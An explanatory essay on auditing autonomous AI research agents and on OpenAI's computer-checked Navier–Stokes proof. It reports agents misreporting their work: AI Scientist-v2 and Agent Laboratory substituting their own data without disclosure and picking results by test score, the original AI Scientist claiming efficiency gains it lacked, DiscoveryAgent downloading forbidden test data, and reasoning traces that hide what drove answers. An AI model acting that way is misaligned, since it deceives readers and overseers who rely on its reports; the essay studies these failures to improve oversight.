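1. A model proposes research ideas and searches a literature database to see whether they are new.
2. The software gets a simple version of the experiment running.
3. It tunes the settings.
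4. It runs the main experiments.
5. It removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.
6. A model writes the paper, and further model calls criticize the text and figures so that it can revise them.

The experiments form a tree of attempts. For each attempt, a model writes a plan and a script, and the software runs the script and plots the results. If the script crashes, or a model that can read images finds a figure unclear, the software marks the attempt as buggy and may try to repair it later. If the attempt isn't buggy, the software may branch an improved version from it. After each round of experiments, a model picks the best attempt, and the software repeats it with different seeds to measure how much the results vary. The software saves each attempt's plan, script, error messages, running time, scores and figures, along with the models' comments on them.

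In 2025, with the organizers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored well enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the project.

Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. The team picked three of the roughly 40 ideas the system produced, ran each several times with different seeds, and submitted the best paper from each. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could pass peer review at least once, not how often it would.

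The accepted paper reported that a certain way of training a neural network did not help it handle new arithmetic expressions. The team read the code and found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, so the test was a poor measure of how the network handled new expressions. The reviewers had asked for a clearer rationale and for experiments on other tasks and types of network, but their criticisms, as Yamada and colleagues summarize them, did not include the overlap.

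### What a full trace contains

A long run can involve thousands of calls to a model, and a log that lists them in order doesn't show which ones a given sentence in the report depends on. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, therefore propose that a trace should also record:

- every script, table, figure and draft, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file
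- which earlier items each of these came from
- each claim in the report, linked to its evidence and, where possible, to the exact value it relies on
- who or what accepted a claim or result, and by what standard
- the results that the agent discarded
- every instruction or approval from a person

Suppose an agent reports that a new method raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the gain in the experiment was smaller. In an ordinary log, the claim may be somewhere in a page of generated text and the true figure in the output of a script. In the proposed format, the claim has its own entry, linked to the right row of the results table, and a checking program marks it "unsupported" because the numbers differ. A reviewer can then list all the unsupported claims without reading the whole log.

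Yin and colleagues concede that developers may not be able to adopt the full scheme soon. A trace should also record the exact version of every model, since companies update and retire models.

### Kosmos links every statement to a source

Kosmos, from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, already makes some of these links. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, using one kind of agent to analyze data and another to search the literature. It stores summaries of their findings in a shared database and uses them to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or a notebook, a file that shows the code and its output.

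In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| What the statement rests on | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
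| An interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The interpretations did worst, although they are often what a reader most wants from a report. There were only 19 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. They are also harder to check from the links, because no single notebook or paper contains the whole inference.

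In one run, Kosmos's interpretation went further than its data. It analyzed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, which protects the brain from injury. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, its estimates almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making more from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't settle this, because they record only the amounts present and not how fast each process was running. A reader who checked the code in the linked notebook could find no errors and still miss this problem.

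### What developers release

Ding and colleagues surveyed what outsiders can get from 24 automated research systems:

| What developers released or disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| Any method of checking that a result was new | 9 of 24 | 38% |

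A trace shows what an agent did in a particular run, out of everything its code allowed. Ding and colleagues count seeds and traces together because either can help outsiders reproduce a run, but a trace is usually more useful. A seed only helps people rerun the agent, and the rerun may diverge because of rounding or fail because the model is no longer available. A trace lets them examine the original run even if nobody can repeat it.

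The survey is small, and one person did the main coding. A second person recoded ten systems using only the papers' abstracts. The two agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials but only 60% of the labels for selection. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code works, so fewer than 83% of the systems may be usable.

### Twenty runs and one success

A third of the systems did not disclose how their developers selected results. This matters because an agent can repeat an experiment cheaply until one run looks good. Suppose a method has no effect, and each run has a 5% chance of showing one by luck. A single run is right 95% of the time. If the agent makes 20 independent runs, the chance that none of them gives a false success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one is therefore

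1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 100 runs it is over 99%. Runs on the same data are not fully independent, which usually lowers these figures but doesn't eliminate the problem.

A reader who knows about all 20 runs can correct for them. One simple way is to divide the 5% threshold by 20 and count a run as a success only if luck would produce its result at most 0.25% of the time. The chance of any false success among the 20 then falls back to about 5%. Readers can't make this correction if the report mentions only the successful run, so a trace needs to include the failures.

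### Two agents and a made-up task

Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether agents report their work honestly. For *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave machine-learning projects to two open-source systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. The final version (Luo et al., 2026) appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026.

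The team invented a task so that the agents could not have seen the answers online. Each item was a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether it was accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in the fourth position. The agents had to write a program that learned the rule from examples.

In one experiment, the team secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong, even a program that has learned the rule perfectly should match only 70% of them. Any score well above that must have come from something other than the intended test.

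AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and reported 97% or more in four of those. It had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, although the prompt included a script for loading the full dataset. It had not trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory also used partial or self-generated data in two of its 20 runs. Neither of its papers from those runs disclosed this, and AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes left it out too.

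NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, reporting on a talk by Shah in Vancouver, describes the agents as fabricating results when experiments went badly. The published experiments support only the narrower claim that the agents substituted data without telling the reader. That is still serious, because a paper that reports 100% accuracy on an easier, homemade dataset misleads readers whatever the reason for the switch.

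The agents also chose poorly among the 20 versions of the task that the team offered as benchmarks. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous scores, and 18% when it could not.

### Choosing the result with the best test score

Choosing a result by its test score is a form of data leakage. Luo and colleagues examined how the two agents choose which experiment to pursue or report. For each agent, they took five experiments from each of 20 projects, and each set of five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. (Validation data are extra examples for comparing versions of a program before the final test.) They then swapped the test scores, so that the best experiment in training had the worst test score and the worst had the best.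 An agent that ignored test scores should have made the same choices as before.

| Experiment chosen | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, swapped scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both agents, especially AI Scientist-v2. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflated the accuracy reported in their papers, because the swapped scores were artificial. In practice, an experiment that does well in training usually does fairly well on the test too.

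AI Scientist-v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. But a better model would not fix the design, which shows the test scores to the model that makes the choice. The simplest remedy is to hide the scores until the choice is final.

Developers of both systems responded. According to NDTV, Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the findings were "worth taking seriously" and that such systems need human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, a senior member of the AI Scientist-v2 team, said the team did not advocate publishing the system's output as it stands.

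### Looking for flaws with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could find such problems. They assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws: poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of accuracy measures, and selection by test score. Half of each set had the flaw. The auditor, another language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

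| What the auditor saw | Flawed projects it flagged | Sound projects it flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code helped most in detecting data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. But the agents had produced no leakage, so the team planted it by editing the code and logs. Planted leakage may be easier or harder to spot than leakage that agents produce.

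An auditor with these error rates would still raise many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 papers were flawed, the auditor would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The warnings could still be useful if a person followed up each one, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting papers automatically. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code for all research that AI systems conduct on their own.

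### Making verification cheap

Publishing a trace is not enough if reading it takes as long as doing the research. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, define an agent as auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them:

E_verify ≪ E_generate

Reviewers may use only the agent's output, the sources it cites and a structured record that connects the two. If they have to rerun experiments or piece together the reasoning from raw logs, the agent fails.

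The rule against rerunning seems too strict for some computational work, where rerunning a script may take seconds and be the easiest check available. But Rasheed and colleagues describe a case that explains their concern about logs. The original AI Scientist tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computation, and it still reported better efficiency. The logs recorded both numbers, but evaluators needed hours to work out what had happened.

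Two of the paper's proposed measures concern the links between claims and evidence. Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source:

coverage = claims with a complete path to a source / all claims

Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source actually supports the claim:

soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations

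If a report makes ten claims and eight of them have a complete path to a source, its coverage is 0.8. If nine of its 12 citations support the claims they are attached to, its soundness is 0.75. An agent could reach perfect coverage by citing something for every sentence, so coverage means little without soundness. Rasheed and colleagues also propose measuring how many of the conflicts between its sources a report discloses, and how many minutes an expert needs to verify each claim.

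Kosmos should have high coverage, because it cites something for every statement. Its soundness is unknown, because the scientists who confirmed 79.4% of its statements worked without its citations. They tested whether the statements were right, not whether the cited notebooks and papers supported them. A statement can be correct even if it cites the wrong notebook, or incorrect because it repeats a mistake in the right one.

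Measuring soundness for thousands of claims requires software to check whether each source supports its claim, and the software can be wrong. Even a high score would show only that the claims agree with their sources, not that they are true.

### DiscoveryAgent and its auditors

In November 2026, a team led from Stanford University described an agent designed for this kind of checking (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, *DiscoveryAgent*). It works in rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis. Between rounds a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis, or let the software pick one. During a round, a "director" model assigns tasks to other models that write code or search the literature, and uses their reports to decide what to do next.

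After every task, the software saves the models' conversations, the results, the report so far and the settings. It also tracks changes to the code, data and figures, and labels each change by round and task. Researchers can go back to a saved point and continue from there.

Reading all this by hand would take too long, so the team built audit agents, separate language models that search the record. A scientist can ask one where a number came from or whether the code matches the description in the report. Normally an audit agent can only read, but in another mode it can rerun an analysis or try a new one. It then has to save its files separately so that nobody confuses them with the original work.

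To test this, the team took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them, for example by raising a score or deleting a caveat. It did this five times with different selections of claims. The auditor, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to find the altered ones. The team scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were really altered) with recall (the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged):

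F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor looking for altered claims achieved an F1 score of 96.5% with DiscoveryAgent's trace, compared with 26.8% with the report alone. For scale, an auditor that flagged 25 claims, 24 of them correctly, and missed one altered claim would have precision, recall and F1 of 96%.

The second figure makes the report look even less useful than it is. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims without reading them would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. The actual auditor could also answer "uncertain", which earned no credit. It probably scored low because it flagged few claims, which was reasonable given that it had no way to check the report.

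The same auditor did less well with traces from Kosmos and from a general-purpose coding agent, partly because of how the traces were organized. In the Kosmos report, the team raised the data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught the change, because the relevant summary only referred to another file for the true value.

DiscoveryAgent's makers designed and ran these tests, including the comparison with competing systems. The altered claims differed from system to system, although DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after the team adjusted for difficulty. The tests measured only whether an auditor notices that a report does not match its trace, so a report that accurately describes a badly designed experiment would pass.

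### Eight human reviewers

The team also inserted 36 errors into a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects and recruited eight people to look for them. Each person had an hour with the paper and the code, and four of them could also use the trace and an audit agent. These four found an average of 3.5 of the inserted errors each. Among the other four, one person found one error and the rest found none, an average of 0.25.

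The difference is large, but the comparison is unfair, because the people without an audit agent were not allowed to use any AI tools. A reviewer with the paper, the code and an ordinary chatbot might have done much better than 0.25. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of the trace from the benefit of having any AI help. Even the people with audit agents missed about 90% of the inserted errors.

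### Errors that nobody planted

The most convincing evidence for audit agents comes from a real case in which DiscoveryAgent downloaded some of the test data it had been told not to obtain. The team had asked it to predict how mutations affect proteins, using a public collection of experiments called ProteinGym. An audit agent noticed that the software was using stored predictions, traced them to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team went back to the end of the fifth round, blocked the websites that hosted the data and continued from there.

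DiscoveryAgent found the test answers online during the task, and this data leakage could have ruined the comparison with other systems. Kosmos also found the answers online during the same task, so the team left Kosmos out of that comparison. The audit found no further access in DiscoveryAgent's later rounds, but the same team carried out the audit with the same kind of audit agent.

Audits also found scientific mistakes. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes in the same genome that descend from a common ancestor. It treated genes as paralogs if their names began with the same letters, which grouped many unrelated genes together and undermined that round's conclusion. In another round, it reported that certain genes were especially promising drug targets. An audit agent redid the analysis and found that much of the apparent link weakened once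 it accounted for how thoroughly each gene had already been studied.

In an astronomy project, DiscoveryAgent trained 190 versions of a model that estimates distances to galaxies. Picking the best of so many risks the kind of selection described above, so Queen and colleagues retrained a few chosen versions and tested them on a separately assembled sample. About 27% of the galaxies in this sample had also appeared in the original training or validation data, but excluding them did not change which model ranked first.

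### Why the written reasoning can mislead

Many traces include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. The model produces this reasoning in the same way as any other text, even though it reads like an explanation. The final answer depends on the whole prompt as well as the reasoning, so something in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

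Researchers often use misleading hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that the user favors it. If the model picks that option because of the hint but doesn't mention the hint, its reasoning has left out the real cause. Researchers also edit the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that part of the reasoning.

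*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments of both kinds. A 2025 test found three models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary language models. But the test used only one type of hint, which appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions with six types of hint. These models write a "thinking" text, often thousands of tokens long, and then a short answer for the user. The thinking and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

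The 10,506 cases probably include some in which the hint made no difference, because a model can choose the same wrong option without the hint. The study also compares two texts that the model wrote, and even if they agree, both may leave out what drove the answer. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the thinking text may be more faithful than the visible answer, which is a good reason to keep the thinking text in the trace.

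The most reliable parts of a trace for an auditor are those the model did not write. The computer that runs a script also records its output, so the log is good evidence of what happened even when the model's account is wrong. When Agent Laboratory replaced the supplied data with its own, the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Luo and colleagues did not need to know whether this was the real reason, because they could see from the code which data the agent had used.

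## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, checked by computer but not retraceable

Auditors need an agent's trace because they usually have no quicker way to check its claims, but in mathematics a computer can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Anyone can run the check. But OpenAI has not released most of the record of how its agents found the proof, so outsiders can't retrace the search or settle an argument about where the ideas came from.

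### A smooth flow that breaks down

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side is the total force on it, so the equation is a form of Newton's second law. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth.

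OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid at rest that a smooth force sets in motion. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't do this, so the result concerns the equations and has no immediate practical use.

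The official problem description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Statements A and B say that smooth flows last forever when no outside force acts. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down under a smooth force, either in unlimited space (C) or in a space that repeats in every direction (D). OpenAI proved C and D.

The force has to be smooth because the problem would otherwise be easy. Anyone could write down a velocity that becomes infinite and calculate the force that produces it, but that force would normally become infinite too. For the force to stay smooth, the terms that become infinite have to cancel, as they can in the much simpler equation du/dt − u² = f. If u = 2/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, then du/dt is 2/(1 − t)² and u² is 4/(1 − t)², so the force is −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite. But if u = 1/(1 − t), then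 du/dt and u² are both 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and u becomes infinite with no force at all.

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already come close to such a cancellation for fluids. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they built flows from an infinite series of layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on their work and found a way to make the combined force smooth.

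### 88 hours and 10,000 agents

OpenAI began training the model behind the proof on August 28 and has not released it. On September 1 its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and they decided to try the new model on all the open ones. They ran it as a system of agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message other agents in the same group.

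The researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B and others C and D. The researchers also set some easier questions. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down with no outside force. This result persuaded the researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, so they moved agents over from the other Clay problems and added the Euler solution to the prompts.

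They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available during the run. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

That group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, work on Navier–Stokes had produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write a version of the proof that a computer could check. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6 million to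 $10 million, based on the prices of OpenAI's best public model.

Nobody, including OpenAI, is likely to repeat this run, because the agents used at least two versions of a model that was still in training. A second search might find a different proof or fail to find one.

### What OpenAI released

| Material | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Written proof | All 166 pages |
| Computer-checkable proof | The full code, with instructions for checking it |
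| Scale of the search | Totals for agents, hours, messages and tokens |
| Prompts | Not published, although OpenAI says it offered to show them all to two mathematicians working on related problems |
| Agents' messages, and the ideas passed between groups | Not published |
| Model weights and training data | Not published |

The missing messages would be the most useful part of the trace, but reading them would take one person more than 700 years without a break. At three-quarters of a word per token, 130 billion tokens is nearly 100 billion words. An auditor would need software to search them, as DiscoveryAgent's makers did for a much smaller record.

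OpenAI had shared a little more about easier results. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a model-written account of how each proof was developed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the model had reconstructed these accounts from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. He also wanted to see the prompts and to know how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

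Later, on October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on other problems, with summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It also gave the number of problems the model had attempted, so readers can tell how often it failed on that set. A summary is much weaker evidence than a trace, because an outsider can't tell what it leaves out. Business Standard mentions no new records from the Navier–Stokes run.

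### What Lean checks

The computer-checkable version is in Lean, a programming language for proofs. In "theorem t : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl", the := separates the statement, "2 + 2 = 4", from the proof, "rfl", which means that both sides work out to the same value. A person or an AI system can write the proof by any method, because a small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed logical rules, so readers have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof.

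Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step in a proof, and Lean will temporarily accept the gap. Another command lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, including any such gap. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a separate project on the same equations, is an example of a clean result, because its list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. One lets mathematicians choose an element from any nonempty collection, and the other two concern when statements or objects count as equal.

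This list also addresses a concern raised by a commenter on a mathematics blog, that OpenAI's long code might contain an axiom that simply assumes the theorem. If the theorem depended on such an axiom, the axiom would appear in the list. The code's repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, also explains how to check the proof with Comparator, a separate program that confirms that a proof matches a given statement and uses only permitted axioms.

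The kernel itself could have a bug. One commenter on Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) feared that a swarm of agents might find and exploit such a bug. Another had heard from people who know Lean well that such bugs are rare, and that an error in the theorem statement is more likely.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose an author defines n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers from 0 up. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always works. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Since n doesn't exist, neither does r. But Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers as 0, so n is 0, r is 1, and the claim becomes 4 = 4, which Lean accepts.

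For Navier–Stokes, people therefore have to read the formal definitions of a smooth force, bounded energy and a solution, and confirm that they match the official problem. This takes far less work than reading the proof. If the Lean version had allowed a rough force, for example, a much easier theorem could have passed the check. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seem to agree the result is correct.

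### Two proofs of one theorem

The Lean check is weaker evidence that the 166-page paper is correct. In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof and the written proof use different arguments in places. They argue that autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean, can produce a valid proof without checking the original one. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

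They demonstrate this with a simple claim about the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

It is true that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, but ChatGPT was given a wrong proof of this and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and stated that neither factor is negative. The factorization is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The statement about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

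The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, so the claim follows. ChatGPT used the correct factors and returned a Lean proof that compiled, but that proof did not confirm the original argument.

The Lean proof can easily differ from the written argument. The AI drafts the proof, Lean reports any errors, and the AI revises it until none remain. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, so the AI can depart from the written argument, and it has to if that argument has a mistake.

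One difference between the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions that repeat across a two-dimensional grid. Given a function F, the lemma provides another function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. To bound the first m derivatives of this new function, the written proof needs bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean proof needs bounds on m + 5.

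The reason is that the two proofs use different ways of counting. A repeating function is a sum of waves, each labeled by a pair of whole numbers k, and the size |k| is larger for shorter waves.

1. Bounding m + 4 derivatives of F makes the strength of its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Finding the new function can multiply the strength of a wave by about |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of the new function can multiply it by another |k|^m.

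What remains is at most about 1/|k|³. The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so the total over all waves behaves like the sum over r of r × 1/r³ = 1/r². This sum is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof leaves 1/|k|⁴, which also gives a finite sum but requires one more derivative of F.

By this count, both versions are correct, and the written one is stronger because it assumes less. The Lean code cited for the lemma proves only the weaker version, so a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere has to check the written argument.

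In the second example, the paper uses a bound on the pressure to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean proof reaches a different bound and avoids a published theorem that the written proof relies on.

Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies at both points, and it described each of them in just over three minutes. They then had to check its answers against both proofs by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming.

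They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, by showing that such translation is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it in every case. The theorem doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate, so it has little bearing on whether people or software could match OpenAI's two proofs line by line.

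A failure at Meta is better evidence of the practical difficulty. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of them. Meta had reported translating 56% of that book's target statements, but the user found that none of the translations were accurate. Meta had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

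OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. That is consistent with the evidence, but it concedes that Lean may have checked only one of them. Anders Hansen, one of the study's three authors, also thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. The theorem is therefore secure, but people still need to check the written proof.

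### Where the ideas came from

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems. They used several AI tools, including Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Like OpenAI's agents, they built on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

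Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it has admitted. The two had been putting all their drafts into Codex. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. He told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence", and that the agents, rather than people, might have had the information.

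OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It first said it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Those two months would include the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the collaboration. OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ, and it acknowledges that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first.

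The two sides also disagree about credit. According to NPR, Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. OpenAI says it offered both of them a joint announcement.

The similarity between the two teams' strategies is weak evidence that OpenAI copied anything, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published theirs and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumor probably helped, however. OpenAI says the rumor prompted the whole effort, and a report that someone has solved a famous problem suggests that the problem is within reach. OpenAI has not said exactly where the rumor came from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed it to the internet, but the physicist and blogger Peter Woit could find no public trace of it dating from as early as September 1.

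Different records would answer different parts of the dispute:

| Question | Record that could help answer it |
|---|---|
| What did OpenAI's staff know about the pair's method, and when? | Dated staff messages about the rumor |
| Did people steer the agents toward statements C and D? | Dated prompts, and the ideas that Codex passed between groups |
| Did the agents read unpublished drafts? | Logs of the files and web pages they opened |
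| Did the drafts become training data? | A searchable copy of the training data |

OpenAI holds all of these but could let an independent auditor inspect them in confidence. The first three could largely settle the questions they bear on. The last could show that the drafts were in the training data, but not that they made a difference, because nobody can trace one idea through the weights of an opaque model. To measure the drafts' effect, OpenAI would have to train another model without them.

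The dispute also matters to researchers with no stake in this proof. Axios points out that they need to know whether they can safely use a company's tools for unpublished work when that company may be working on the same problem.

### A proof that teaches little

Mathematicians value a proof partly for the methods it gives them, and so far they have found little to use in OpenAI's. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the paper. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how each idea leads to the next. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. On September 11, Maynard and 24 other Fields medalists published a statement about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

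The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found makes the paper even harder to use. A reader who gets stuck on a step would naturally look for it in the Lean code, where every detail is explicit, but the code may follow a different argument at that point.

Buckmaster concedes that his and Alpöge's papers, like OpenAI's, were rushed and not well written. In August Alpöge announced a proof about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calls the paper "so poorly written", according to Quanta Magazine. Fortnow suggests that one reason for the haste is that researchers now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way that anyone can follow.

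### What a lab should disclose

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Woit (2026) argued in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should adopt the standards of experimental science. Anyone who uses AI agents to get a proof would have to explain in detail how they did it. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI would have to document which agents it used, what data they were trained on, and what prompts it gave them and when. Woit's main reason is that other mathematicians could then learn the method and improve it. The record would also help settle priority, and journals could treat a result differently if someone got it just by typing in the problem.

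Elchanan Mossel had asked for more in June. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, wants four things made public for any discovery that people credit to an AI system:

- the code that trained the model
- all the training data, in searchable form
- the model's design and weights
- the complete log of prompts and responses

Mossel worries that outsiders can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or repeated someone else's idea without credit. The training data would help show whether the idea was already there, and the log would show how much the researchers supplied. Mossel also wants to know about failed attempts. OpenAI has published none of the four for the Navier–Stokes model. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models, so at least some companies can meet the demand.

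Commenters raised several objections to Woit's proposal, including that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics. Nobody asks human mathematicians to document the moment an idea came to them, they argued, so it seems unfair to demand this of a machine. Woit replied that the proposal is meant to help mathematicians understand and cope with powerful new tools, and isn't about reproducibility.

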